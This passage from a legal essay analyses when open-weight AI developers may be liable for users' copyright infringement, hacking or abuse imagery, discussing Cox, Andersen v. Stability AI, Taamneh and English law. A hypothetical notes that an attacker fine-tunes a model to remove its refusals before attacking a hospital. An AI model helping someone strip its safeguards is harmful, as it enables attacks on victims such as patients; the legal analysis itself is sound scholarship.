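In *Nazemian*, Tigar dismissed the authors' vicarious claim but allowed them to amend it. They had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it had any legal right or practical ability to stop customers from obtaining pirated books. They also had not shown that access to The Pile attracted customers to the toolkit.

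The same objections apply with more force to a developer whose users have downloaded the model's weights. The original licence for Stable Diffusion reserved a right to restrict unlawful use "remotely or otherwise", but the developer had no means of doing this to a copy on someone's own computer, so the clause is weak evidence of an ability to supervise. The financial link is also weak, since the download is usually free. A developer may earn money from the model in other ways, such as selling a hosted version, but the claimant would have to connect that income to infringement by people who downloaded the weights.

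American law on vicarious liability favours a company that releases its weights over one that runs a hosted service, because the operator of a hosted service can supervise users and often charges them. Smith's fallback findings in *Getty* would have had the opposite effect, since they treated the download as an unlawful import but did not cover the hosted service.

### Applying the rules to a general-purpose open-weight model

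Suppose a company publishes a model that can draw almost anything, and some users make pictures of Disney characters with it. Under the majority's rule in *Cox*, Disney would find it very hard to hold the company liable for those pictures. The model plainly has substantial lawful uses, so it is not tailored to infringement. The company probably knows that some users infringe, but that knowledge is not enough to make it liable. It also has less control over its users than Cox, which could disconnect a household.

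Disney would probably lose under Sotomayor's approach as well. The developer does not know who its users are, and many of them get the model from people who have altered and republished it. These republishers resemble the resellers who bought internet access from Cox.

Tigar's focus on the scripts does not help plaintiffs much against the model itself. A script is a separate file that does one job, but nobody can point to a part of the weights that only draws Mickey Mouse. A small add-on file fine-tuned to reproduce one character is a better target. Its publisher might be liable for tailoring it to infringement, and its title and description could be evidence of inducement. The publisher would probably claim some lawful uses, such as parody, so the disagreement between Ginsburg and Breyer over how much lawful use is enough could matter. Thomas took his definition of tailoring from Ginsburg's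 opinion but did not discuss that question.

Rights holders object that a model is not comparable to a video recorder or an internet connection because it supplies the work itself. A Betamax owner needed a broadcast of the film before he could copy it, and an internet provider carries files that its subscribers already have. In *MiniMax* the studios alleged that the videos often included details, backgrounds and costumes that the user had not asked for. According to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, Midjourney answers this kind of argument by saying that its tool makes new pictures from general patterns at the user's request, as an artist would.

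The rights holders are right about the technical difference, but it does not fit easily into contributory infringement after *Cox*, because the test is what the company intended, not how much its product contributed. It matters more to a claim of direct infringement, where the claimant must show volitional conduct, or to a claim that the weights themselves contain a copy of the work.

How a developer trained, tested and promoted its model could help to prove that it intended users to infringe. Training on a studio's films does not show this by itself, because the developer may only have wanted the model to learn what films look like. Testing whether the finished model could draw particular characters, and releasing the version that drew them best, would be much stronger evidence. So would public statements promoting that ability. The artists suing Stability AI rely on inducement, so their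 claim depends on evidence of this kind.

### The English rule: *CBS Songs v. Amstrad*

English law has no separate doctrine of contributory infringement. The claimant must show that the company authorised the copying or was an accessory to it, and the leading case on selling copying equipment favours the seller even more than *Cox* does.

Amstrad sold a hi-fi system with two cassette decks, which made it easy to copy one tape onto another. Its advertisements said that customers could copy their favourite cassettes, with a footnote warning that some copying required permission. The record companies argued that Amstrad was encouraging its customers to infringe copyright. In *CBS Songs v. Amstrad* (1988) the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled for Amstrad on every point.

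Lord Templeman held that Amstrad had not authorised any infringement, because it had given buyers the power to copy but not the right. He said that a person who encourages infringement is generally liable only if he addresses an individual infringer and can be shown to "identifiably procure a particular infringement". Amstrad had not procured an infringement, because an advertisement to the public does not meet that test. Amstrad and its customers had no common design either, because each buyer decided alone what to copy and Amstrad had no control after the sale.

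An open-weight developer could rely on almost all of this. It gives users the power to make infringing pictures, normally forbids them to do so, and has no control over what they make after the download. Even a campaign like MiniMax's might not make a developer an accessory in England, since its advertisements were addressed to the public. Using the characters in the advertisements could infringe copyright, however. A more active company can also be liable for its users' infringement. In *Twentieth Century Fox v. Newzbin* (2010), the High Court held that a website had authorised and procured its members' infringement because it organised links to pirated films for them and encouraged its editors to add more.

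### When the user commits a crime

*Cox* would not bind a court hearing a cyberattack victim's claim, but developers will probably cite it. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, Mann expects the decision to appear in disputes about AI systems that go wrong without anyone intending it.

Some of this reasoning would transfer to cases where someone uses a released model to cause harm. Where liability depends on intending to help the wrongdoer, a developer could argue that publishing a useful model, knowing that a few strangers will abuse it, does not amount to intending the abuse. Its safeguards might count as evidence that it discouraged the abuse, just as Cox's warnings counted in Cox's favor, even if the attacker had removed them.

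Thomas's main reason for refusing to expand copyright liability was that Congress had not provided for it in the Copyright Act. That reason would not apply to negligence, which judges created and have always developed themselves. The Betamax rule would also be a poor test of a dangerous release, because a court applying it considers only whether the lawful uses are substantial and ignores how bad the unlawful ones are. That may be acceptable when the harm is a lost sale, but a model that helped a million programmers and one person who wanted to poison a city's water would easily pass.

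The Lords held in *Amstrad* that the company owed copyright owners no duty in negligence to prevent or discourage copying by its customers. But the record companies' loss was purely financial, and English courts are slower to impose a duty of care for financial loss than for physical injury. A person hurt in an attack would not face that obstacle, although the court would still have to justify holding the developer liable for a criminal's act. The victim would not have to prove that the developer wanted the attack, because negligence is based on carelessness.

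## The inducement claim in Andersen v. Stability AI

Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023. They now accuse Stability of inducing infringement by letting anyone download Stable Diffusion for free, so their suit could show whether an open release can by itself count as encouraging infringement.

In October 2023 Judge William Orrick, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed every claim in the artists' first complaint except the claim that Stability had copied pictures to train Stable Diffusion. He let the artists amend the complaint, but they had to explain what they meant by saying that the model contained "compressed copies" of the training pictures. If they meant that it held mathematical instructions for rebuilding a picture, they had to say so and give supporting facts.

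The new complaint added seven artists, a fourth defendant (Runway) and the inducement claim. On 7 May 2024 Orrick announced that he intended to let the claims of direct and induced infringement proceed (Porterfield, *Judge dismisses most of artists' copyright lawsuit against AI image generators*, 2024). He did so on 12 August in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024).

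The parties are still preparing their evidence. In 2026, Orrick has postponed the summary judgment hearing twice, first from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027 and then, over Stability's opposition, to 29 September 2027. He wrote that he did not expect to grant further postponements. PayAuthors reports that the first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026 and the written motions on 17 June 2027. At the September hearing, Orrick will also consider whether the artists may sue on behalf of a whole class of copyright owners. He has not set a trial date, and a trial before 2028 is unlikely.

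### Why Orrick let the claim proceed

Stability argued first that the inducement claim was really a direct infringement claim. It reasoned that if Stable Diffusion contains the artists' pictures, distributing the model also distributes the pictures, which would infringe regardless of what users do. Judge Orrick replied that whether the claim is for direct or induced infringement depends on how the model works and how people other than Stability use it. He left any overlap between the claims for summary judgment.

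Whether the weights contain copies determines which act infringes. If they do, everyone who downloads them makes another copy. If they hold only general patterns, nobody infringes until a user generates a picture too similar to an artist's work, and Stability could be liable for that only by encouraging it.

Stability also argued that the artists had not alleged any clear statement or active step promoting infringement, as *Grokster* requires. The artists pointed to a remark that Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, made in a September 2022 interview, according to EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026). He said the company had squeezed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate any of those", as well as variations on them. Stability called this an isolated choice of word. It added that proof of active encouragement was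 especially important because the artists did not dispute that Stable Diffusion had substantial lawful uses.

Stability relied on the Betamax rule, but Orrick rejected the comparison with the video recorder for two reasons. Universal and Disney had lost after they gathered evidence and found none that Sony wanted its customers to infringe, whereas the artists had not yet had the chance to gather evidence. The artists also alleged that Stable Diffusion, unlike a video recorder, was built largely on copyrighted works and necessarily draws on copies or protected parts of them when it runs. If so, Orrick thought, it was plausible that users infringed simply by operating Stable Diffusion, and that it "was created to facilitate that infringement by design". He supported this inference with Mostaque's remark and with research showing that image models sometimes reproduce training pictures.

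Orrick had to decide only whether the claim was plausible, not whether the allegations were true. DeviantArt asked him to consider the full paper by Carlini and colleagues, which found very few near-copies of training pictures, and Runway asked him to consider three academic articles in full. He refused both because the artists disputed what the research implied. He also left open whether the model reproduces pictures by design, as the artists say, or because of a glitch, as Stability says. Barry Sookman, a lawyer who analysed the order, stresses that the standard for a complaint is low and that Orrick did not decide whether fair use would excuse the defendants.

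### Four defendants in different roles

The artists sued four companies but brought the inducement claim only against Stability and Runway, the two they say distributed the model.

| Defendant | Alleged role | Copyright claims that survived | Trade mark claims that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Trained and released versions 2.0 and XL | Direct infringement; inducement | None brought |
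| Runway | Helped to develop Stable Diffusion; released version 1.5 | Direct infringement; inducement | None brought |
| Midjourney | Trained its own models; used Stable Diffusion in its hosted service | Direct infringement | False endorsement; imitation of the artists' distinctive look |
| DeviantArt | Used version 1.4 in its hosted service, DreamUp | Direct infringement | None brought |

Orrick permanently dismissed the claims that the companies had removed identifying marks such as signatures, because the artists did not allege that any output was identical to one of their works. He also dismissed the unjust enrichment claims, but let the artists amend them.

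The artists' inducement claim against Stability covers only versions 2.0 and XL, which Stability published itself. This avoids the problem Getty had in London, where Smith held that Stability was not responsible for the release of v1.x on the CompVis pages.

Runway objected that nobody there had made Mostaque's remark. Orrick thought the claim could proceed without such a remark. Runway had allegedly helped to train the model, and so knew that it drew on the training pictures. It had also distributed the model on popular coding websites and sold products that included it. This reasoning now looks weak, because knowledge and distribution are not enough under *Cox*. The artists will probably need evidence of what Runway itself said or did to encourage copying.

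Midjourney does not face an inducement claim in this suit, although the evidence that it promoted imitation is more direct. Its chief executive posted a list of about 4,700 artists to advertise the styles its service could produce, and the company displayed users' pictures made with some of the plaintiffs' names. Five of the plaintiffs rely on this for their trade mark claims. They say customers would think the artists had endorsed the service, and that it imitates the recognisable look of their work.

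DeviantArt, which had not trained any model, argued that if using Stable Diffusion made it liable, the millions of others who had downloaded and used the model would be liable too. Orrick held that it was enough for the artists to allege that copies or protected parts of their works remained in the model. If the artists prove this, DeviantArt may be right about the other users, since a company that installs the weights on its own servers would be copying those works, subject to fair use. Orrick noted that another judge had rejected a similar theory about Meta's Llama in *Kadrey*, but thought the allegations about image generators were materially different.

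### What the artists must prove after *Cox*

The Supreme Court decided *Cox* 19 months after Orrick's order. The artists must now prove that Stability intended people to use Stable Diffusion to infringe, by showing that it either induced infringement or tailored the model to it. They must also prove that somebody did infringe. *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* (Robertson, 2026) reported that AI companies began citing the ruling against such claims within weeks.

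Mostaque's remark is useful evidence of inducement because he headed the company and was speaking publicly about what its product could do. A jury could take "recreate" as an advertisement for copying. But he did not tell anyone to copy a picture, and he did not mention a particular artist or work in the quoted words. MiniMax allegedly put the studios' characters in its own advertisements, which is much clearer evidence of inducement. On its own, Mostaque's remark shows that he believed the model could reproduce its training pictures, which is closer to knowledge than to encouragement.

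Mostaque's remark was also wrong if he meant it literally, since the file is far too small to hold every training picture. Stability can say he was exaggerating. The artists can answer that exaggerating a product's ability to copy still promotes copying, but they would have to find users who copied their works in response. Mostaque also spoke after the release of v1.x and before the release of version 2.0, so he was describing a model that the inducement claim against Stability does not cover.

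The artists therefore need more evidence, and they are most likely to find it in internal documents. The messages that came out in London, in which staff expected trouble over copyrighted training data, would not be enough because they concern Stability's own copying, not what it wanted users to copy. A plan to attract customers by offering imitations of named artists would be much stronger evidence. Even then, the artists would have to prove that users infringed their copyrights, and copyright does not protect style.

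Tailoring is harder for the artists to show. The test in *Cox* is whether the product has substantial or commercially significant lawful uses, and a model that can draw an original landscape plainly does, even though Orrick's inference that Stable Diffusion facilitates infringement "by design" sounds like tailoring. Runway objected that the artists had not even alleged that its models lacked such uses. Orrick rejected the objection in 2024, but the artists could not rely on tailoring now without addressing it. They also cannot easily copy the authors suing NVIDIA, because they have no separate script to target.

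Both arguments would be stronger if the artists proved that the weights contain their works. Stability encouraged people to download the model, and each download would then copy those works. The artists could also say that the model has no lawful use, because even a person who draws a landscape with it must first copy a file that contains their pictures. Stability would answer that downloading the model is fair use, and that the artists had returned to a direct infringement claim.

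Stability could also argue that it did not think it was encouraging anything unlawful. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a company induces infringement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe, or deliberately avoids finding out. The Court drew on patent law in *Cox*, so a judge might apply the same rule to copyright. Smith's ruling that the weights are not an infringing copy would then help Stability show that its view of the law was at least reasonable, although she applied a different, English statute and ruled years after the releases.

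### Getty's American suit

Getty sued Stability in Delaware in February 2023, but dropped that suit in August 2025 and filed a new one in California, where Stability accepted the court's jurisdiction. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that Getty accuses Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs for training. Getty sues for direct copyright infringement, false copyright information, and several kinds of trade mark infringement and unfair competition. Unlike the artists, it does not claim contributory infringement.

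Stability asked Judge Trina Thompson to dismiss all of Getty's claims except the direct copyright claim. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 23 April 2026) dismissed only the claim about false copyright information. Getty had argued that the distorted watermarks on generated pictures were false statements about who owned them. The statute requires knowledge that the information is false and an intention to induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. Thompson held that Getty had adequately alleged the knowledge but not the intention, because its complaint appeared to concede that the watermarks were accidental by-products of training. She gave Getty until 7 May to amend.

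Thompson drew the same distinction as *Cox* between knowing that a product does something and wanting it to, though she was not applying that case. She was less willing than Orrick to infer purpose from how a model works. He deferred the question of whether copying was a glitch or a design choice, while she would not let a claim requiring specific intent proceed on allegations that described a by-product. Stability will probably make a similar argument, and it is a good one unless the artists can show that someone at the company wanted the model to reproduce their works.

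The trade mark claims survived because customers might plausibly think that Getty was connected with Stability. Thompson treated the watermarked pictures as Stability's own goods even though users had written the prompts, much as Smith did in London. Thompson referred to paying subscribers but did not discuss people who ran downloaded copies, whereas Smith expressly covered both.

### The EVOX suit

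EVOX Productions filed its complaint in Los Angeles on 2 July 2026, three months after *Cox*, and its lawyers wrote the contributory claim to fit the new rule. They allege that Stability, Runway and DeviantArt distributed their image generators "with the object of promoting their use to infringe", a phrase adapted from *Grokster*. Their main evidence against Stability is the same remark by Mostaque, in which they say he told the public that the product's purpose was to reproduce training pictures. They also allege that the companies released the generators for free and did not adopt filters or other measures to prevent copying.

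These additions do not help much. Developers give software away for many reasons, and a free download reaches lawful users as well as infringing ones. Under *Grokster*, a developer's failure to add filters cannot prove intent without other evidence. EVOX argues that filters were feasible, and cites Google's decision to block pictures of Disney characters in Gemini. But Google hosts Gemini, so its users cannot remove the filter as they could with a downloaded model.

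EVOX also sues Hugging Face, which hosted the model and wrote on 16 August 2022 that it was "looking forward to the full public release". That statement shows enthusiasm for the launch but not for infringement. The direct claim against Hugging Face is stronger, because EVOX alleges that the site distributed a dataset containing 225 actual EVOX photographs. It concerns pictures that anyone can open and compare, so it does not depend on what the weights contain.

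The claim about generated pictures has a further problem, because EVOX bases it on AI pictures that are similar to its photographs of the same cars, such as a 2021 Ford Explorer seen from the same angle with the same soft shadow. PayAuthors reports that Stability, in its motion of 12 October, calls this an attempt to own a photographic "look". Stability also argues that users make the pictures, that the contributory claim fails under *Cox*, and that EVOX sued too late. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and Stability says the model and the datasets were public by October 2022. EVOX says it could not have discovered the copying before July 2023. Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model.

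The hearing in EVOX's case is set for 11 January 2027, eight months before the one in *Andersen*, so EVOX may get the first ruling on whether Mostaque's remark is enough to show inducement after *Cox*. The judge could avoid the question by accepting one of Stability's other arguments.

A ruling for EVOX on this point would worry other open-weight developers, because most releases are free, users can remove the filters, and developers publish claims about what their models can do. If a company advertised that its model could break into any corporate network, the victim of an attack would quote the advertisement just as EVOX quotes Mostaque. The same claim in a safety report warning network owners to prepare would show that the company knew of the danger, but it would be poor evidence that the company wanted anyone attacked.

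## Aiding and abetting, and models built for crime

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model free of charge, under a licence that forbids attacks on computer systems. The developer knows from its own tests that the model can break into weakly defended networks. A stranger downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals and uses it to shut down a hospital's network. The hospital cancels operations and sends ambulances elsewhere. Nobody can find the stranger, so the hospital sues the developer.

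The hospital could claim that the developer aided and abetted the attack. Most such claims in the United States arise under state law. Many state courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of judge-made law, under which anyone who knows that another person is committing a wrong and gives them substantial help or encouragement is liable. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected aiding-and-abetting claims in two recent cases, one about social networks and one about guns.

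### The nightclub attack

On 1 January 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that lets American victims of terrorism recover damages from anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to the act that injured them. They alleged that ISIS had used the companies' sites for years to recruit and raise money, that the recommendation algorithms had shown its posts to likely sympathisers, and that the companies knew this and removed too little of the material.

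In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court started its analysis of aiding and abetting from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), as Congress had directed. In that case, Linda Hamilton had laundered the goods that her partner, Bernard Welch, stole. Welch killed a householder during one burglary, and the *Halberstam* court held Hamilton liable for the death, although she was not there, because he relied on her every time he went out to steal.

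The *Halberstam* court listed six factors for deciding whether help was substantial: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, the helper's presence, relationship to the wrongdoer and state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Thomas warned against treating them as a checklist. The question is whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong in order to make it succeed. A claimant who can show only minor help needs stronger proof of a guilty mind than one who can show direct and extraordinary help.

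The family's case was weak on both. ISIS got the same service as everyone else, and the algorithms matched any kind of post with people likely to want it. The family did not allege that Masharipov had ever used the sites. They mostly complained that the companies had failed to act, and courts rarely treat a failure to act as aiding and abetting unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. Thomas compared the companies to telephone networks, which are not accomplices in drug deals their customers arrange by phone.

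### Mexico's suit against the gun makers

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they had helped dealers sell weapons unlawfully to traffickers who supplied Mexican drug cartels. Congress had passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005 to stop suits that sought to make gun companies pay for crimes committed with their products. One exception covers a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and so causes the harm. Mexico argued that aiding the dealers' unlawful sales met this exception. The federal appeals court in Boston agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the Supreme Court reversed in June 2025.

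The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion. She had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But an ordinary merchant who knows that some customers will misuse his goods is not an accomplice unless he does something further to promote the crime.

Kagan's example of a guilty supplier came from *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). A mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

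Mexico had nothing comparable. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico did not name the rogue dealers or show that the manufacturers knew who they were. It also objected to the guns themselves, including military-style rifles and models with Spanish names that cartel members coveted. Kagan answered that many law-abiding people buy the same guns. Finally, Mexico complained that the manufacturers had not designed tamper-proof serial numbers. Kagan held that failing to do so, which federal law does not require, did not amount to joining in the crime.

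No statute gives AI developers the immunity that gun makers have. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that Mexico could not win under the gun makers' statute merely by proving negligence, whereas the hospital can claim that the developer was negligent even if the aiding-and-abetting claim fails.

The immunity may also limit how much the developer can rely on Kagan's opinion. She supported her conclusion by noting that Mexico's reading of the exception would have removed most of the immunity, a point with no equivalent in a suit about AI. Justice Jackson added that she was not deciding whether the same conduct might be aiding and abetting under the common law. But most of Kagan's reasoning came from general cases on aiding and abetting, so the developer can fairly cite it.

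### How close this comes to the copyright rule

The reasoning in these two cases is very close to that in *Cox*, in which Thomas also wrote the main opinion. In all three, the Court held that it was not enough to make a company liable that it had offered something useful to the public on equal terms, knew that some customers would misuse it, and could have done more to stop them.

Yet the majority in *Cox* cited neither *Taamneh* nor *Smith & Wesson*, which appear only in Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, relied on the Court's earlier copyright rulings and on *Central Bank of Denver*, a securities case. *Cox* therefore does not decide what aiding and abetting means in general.

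The aiding and abetting test is also more flexible. After *Cox*, a copyright owner must prove inducement or tailoring. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that this will make it harder to hold AI companies liable for what users generate. A crime victim can instead rely on any combination of help and knowledge that amounts to culpable participation. Even if the developer neither advertised its model for crime nor built it for that purpose, the hospital could still win by showing that the developer knew enough about a particular attacker and helped him anyway.

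### The hospital's claim

The hospital starts from a stronger position than the nightclub victims, because the attacker used the developer's model to commit the wrong itself, and the model may have done most of the skilled work. Thomas wrote that courts can infer culpable help more easily when the defendant's acts are directly linked to the wrong. Publishing a model is also an act, not just a failure to stop someone, although Thomas held that creating a platform for the general public is not culpable in itself.

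The other factors favour the developer. It had no relationship with the attacker and was not present. It gave him the same file as everyone else, under a licence that prohibited using it for attacks. That licence is some evidence of what the developer wanted, even though a licence that nobody enforces will not stop a criminal. The attacker also had to change the model before using it.

The hospital might argue that the developer should have made refusals that nobody could remove. As an argument about aiding and abetting, this would probably fail for the same reason as Mexico's argument about serial numbers. So the developer's general knowledge that some users will attack networks is probably not enough to make it liable for aiding and abetting. A state court could take a broader view, since neither ruling binds it on its own state's tort law. Jackson noted in *Taamneh* that general principles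 do not necessarily carry over from one context to another.

### What the test results add

The hospital has a good answer to the comparison with Twitter, because Twitter knew only that terrorists were among its users, while the developer had watched its model break into networks like the hospital's. In *Taamneh*, Justice Thomas left room for liability when a supplier provides "such dangerous wares" that selling them to a terrorist group could count as aiding a foreseeable attack, and he thought such cases might need less proof of a guilty mind. The hospital could argue that a model with proven hacking ability is such a product.

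The hospital can strengthen this argument with arithmetic. If a million people download the model and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it for an attack, the chance that nobody will is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 0.005%. The developer can therefore be almost certain that somebody will use its model for a crime. As Sotomayor pointed out in *Cox*, the law sometimes treats a person who is substantially certain of a result as having intended it.

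The best reply is that the tests show what the model can do, not who will misuse it. A gun maker knows what a rifle does to a human body, and Kagan accepted that the manufacturers knew of unlawful sales, but that knowledge did not make them accomplices. In Thomas's example of dangerous goods, the supplier sells to a terrorist group, and in *Direct Sales* the pharmacy knew its customer and had received official warnings. But the developer in the hospital example knows of no particular attacker, and on the figures above, the chance that any one download leads to an attack is 0.001%.

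The newer Restatement (Third) of Torts advises courts to apply the substantial-certainty rule only where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in a particular area. Otherwise a company that builds skyscrapers would be treated as intending the injuries it can statistically expect among its workers. The hospital is one of many thousands of organisations with weak networks, so the developer did not intend the attack in this sense.

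This reply seems right to me for the law of aiding and abetting, but it would be weaker if the developer learned more. Suppose police told the developer that a named gang was attacking hospitals with the model, and an employee then helped the gang get a new version running. That would resemble the pharmacy's conduct towards its doctor. If the developer published the new version for everyone, the case would be harder, because the gang would have received no special treatment. The test results on their own matter more to whether the developer was careless.

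### A model trained and advertised for break-ins

If the developer had trained the model for intrusion and advertised it as a way into any company's network, the advertisement would be evidence of encouragement and the training evidence of tailoring. The hospital would still have to connect them to the attack, for example by showing that the attacker chose the model because of the advertisement. If most of the developer's customers were criminals, the hospital could also argue that the developer's help was so pervasive that it covered every attack, as Hamilton's covered every burglary.

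Tailoring is harder to apply to a model than to a simple tool, because even a model fine-tuned for hacking will nearly always have some lawful use, such as translating a menu. A court would do better to ask what the last stage of training added, by comparing the model with the version the developer started from. Judge Tigar similarly looked at NVIDIA's download scripts separately from the rest of its toolkit. Both sides can compare the two versions if the earlier weights are also public.

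The developer's records would show which data its staff selected and which behaviour they rewarded. Training on software flaws is consistent with defensive security work, because testers break into networks with the owners' permission. Rewarding a model for destroying backups or writing ransom demands is much harder to explain, since testers don't need to do either on a client's live network. A court would also look at where the developer sold the model, whom it addressed, and what help it gave buyers who described a crime.

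Two real cases about ordinary software help show when supplying a tool becomes aiding and abetting. Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling other people's computers remotely that could steal passwords and switch on webcams, and sold it on a hacking forum. He had described it as a tool for legitimate administrators, but in 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted he had known that some buyers meant to use it maliciously. A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

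Cobalt Strike is a program that security testers use to imitate attackers, and ransomware gangs use cracked copies of it. In 2023 its maker, Fortra, sued alongside Microsoft and a health-sector security group and obtained an American court order against those copies. The claimants linked the copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations. Fortra vets its customers, however, which a developer cannot do if it publishes weights for anyone to download.

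Some criminals have already built products on open models. In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold on a criminal forum. Its seller said he had built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, and trained it on material about malware. On the reasoning in *Smith & Wesson*, the seller is a far better target for a lawsuit than EleutherAI, which released a general-purpose text model and had no part in the sale.

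English criminal law is stricter about hacking tools. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to supply an article, including a program or electronic data, believing that it is likely to be used to commit a hacking offence. Prosecutors do not have to show that the supplier wanted it to be used that way. Test results and reports of past misuse could help prove the belief. The developer would argue that a model is not "likely" to be used for hacking just because one downloader in 100,000 will commit a crime, and the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether people widely use the article for lawful purposes. A conviction would not automatically entitle the hospital to compensation.

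### Laws and suits about image generators

Parliament has gone further for tools that make child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ..." such images, or to possess or supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the section can cover both weights files and hosted models. The maximum sentence is five years, and a director who consents to a company's offence also commits it.

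The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April, but the offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, when the official text still marked it as prospective.

The words "made or adapted for use" most naturally refer to purpose. If mere ability were enough, the section would cover a general image model, and perhaps an ordinary drawing program, whose maker had reason to suspect what it could do. But the section has no exception for things with substantial lawful uses. Someone who fine-tunes a model to make abuse images could not avoid liability by showing that it can also draw landscapes. The Betamax rule might protect him in a copyright case, but this offence shows that a legislature can exclude that defence when the harm is serious enough.

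A person charged with possessing or supplying an image generator of this kind has a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Sites that store other people's files have separate protection, but they lose it if they learn that a file is such a generator and do not promptly remove it or disable access. A hosting site such as Hugging Face would therefore have to act on a specific warning. English companies can commit the offence through acts abroad, so they could still be liable if they moved the work to a foreign server.

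The UK has also created offences covering tools that make fake intimate pictures, often called nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, introduces guidance for the police on them.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turned photographs of clothed women and girls into fake nudes. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. His office said that people had adapted open-source image models to make pornography, but it did not sue the models' original developers. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind ClothOff, a similar service that a classmate had used on a photograph of her.

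These suits depend less on a theory of secondary liability than the hospital does, because the services make the pictures themselves and removing clothes from photographs is their whole business. Liability is less clear for general-purpose chatbots. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised pictures of her that its chatbot Grok had made for users. Her lawyers called Grok an unsafe product and a public nuisance, claims that do not require proof that xAI set out to help the people who requested the pictures.

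Training data can be evidence of a developer's purpose, but it can also contain criminal material by accident. LAION assembled LAION-5B, a list of links to pictures with their captions, automatically from the web. David Thiel found suspected abuse images in it using software that compares pictures with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so he did not have to view them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped to confirm more than 1,000 of them. LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 published a version without 2,236 suspect links.

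These entries made up less than one in a million of the dataset's pictures, and nobody showed that the people who trained Stable Diffusion wanted them there, so they are poor evidence that anyone built the model to make abuse images. Thiel also thought that a model could produce such images by combining what it had learned separately about children and about adult pornography. A developer that checks its data for illegal pictures could therefore still release a model with this ability.

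Thiel's report did give developers new knowledge. He urged people to stop distributing models that were based on version 1.5 and lacked safeguards. Runway removed that version from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, after others had copied and altered it many times. Under the American cases, a company that kept offering it after reading the report would still have only general knowledge of misuse. Someone who fine-tuned it on abuse pictures to make more of them would have shown that purpose by choosing that data.

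## Negligence in releasing a dangerous model

A developer can be negligent without intending harm, because negligence depends on whether it took reasonable care. If a stranger uses a released model to shut down a hospital's network, the developer's general knowledge that some users commit crimes is probably not enough to make it liable for aiding and abetting. But the same knowledge helps the hospital in a negligence claim, because it shows that the developer could foresee such an attack and had a reason to guard against it.

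The hospital must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the attack, and that the law compensates the kind of loss it suffered. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, concludes that American developers owe a general duty of care even without a new statute, and that they face considerable liability if they release models without rigorous safety procedures. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers. The two works are not independent, since Ramakrishnan worked on both, and the law professor Gabriel Weil disputes several of his points.

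No well-known negligence suit has been brought against an open-weight developer over a user's crime. The early American tort suits that Ramakrishnan lists are against Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI, over chatbots that the companies host. In one suit against OpenAI, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who stalked her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she also alleges that the company called her abuse report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. A developer of downloadable weights has no account to restrict, so the hospital would have to base its claim on the decision to release the model.

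### Whether the developer owes the hospital a duty

The lack of any dealings between the hospital and the developer does not by itself rule out a duty of care. A driver owes a duty to pedestrians he has never met, and under the Restatement (Third) of Torts anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of care. The hospital's claim is harder because a criminal chose to do the harm.

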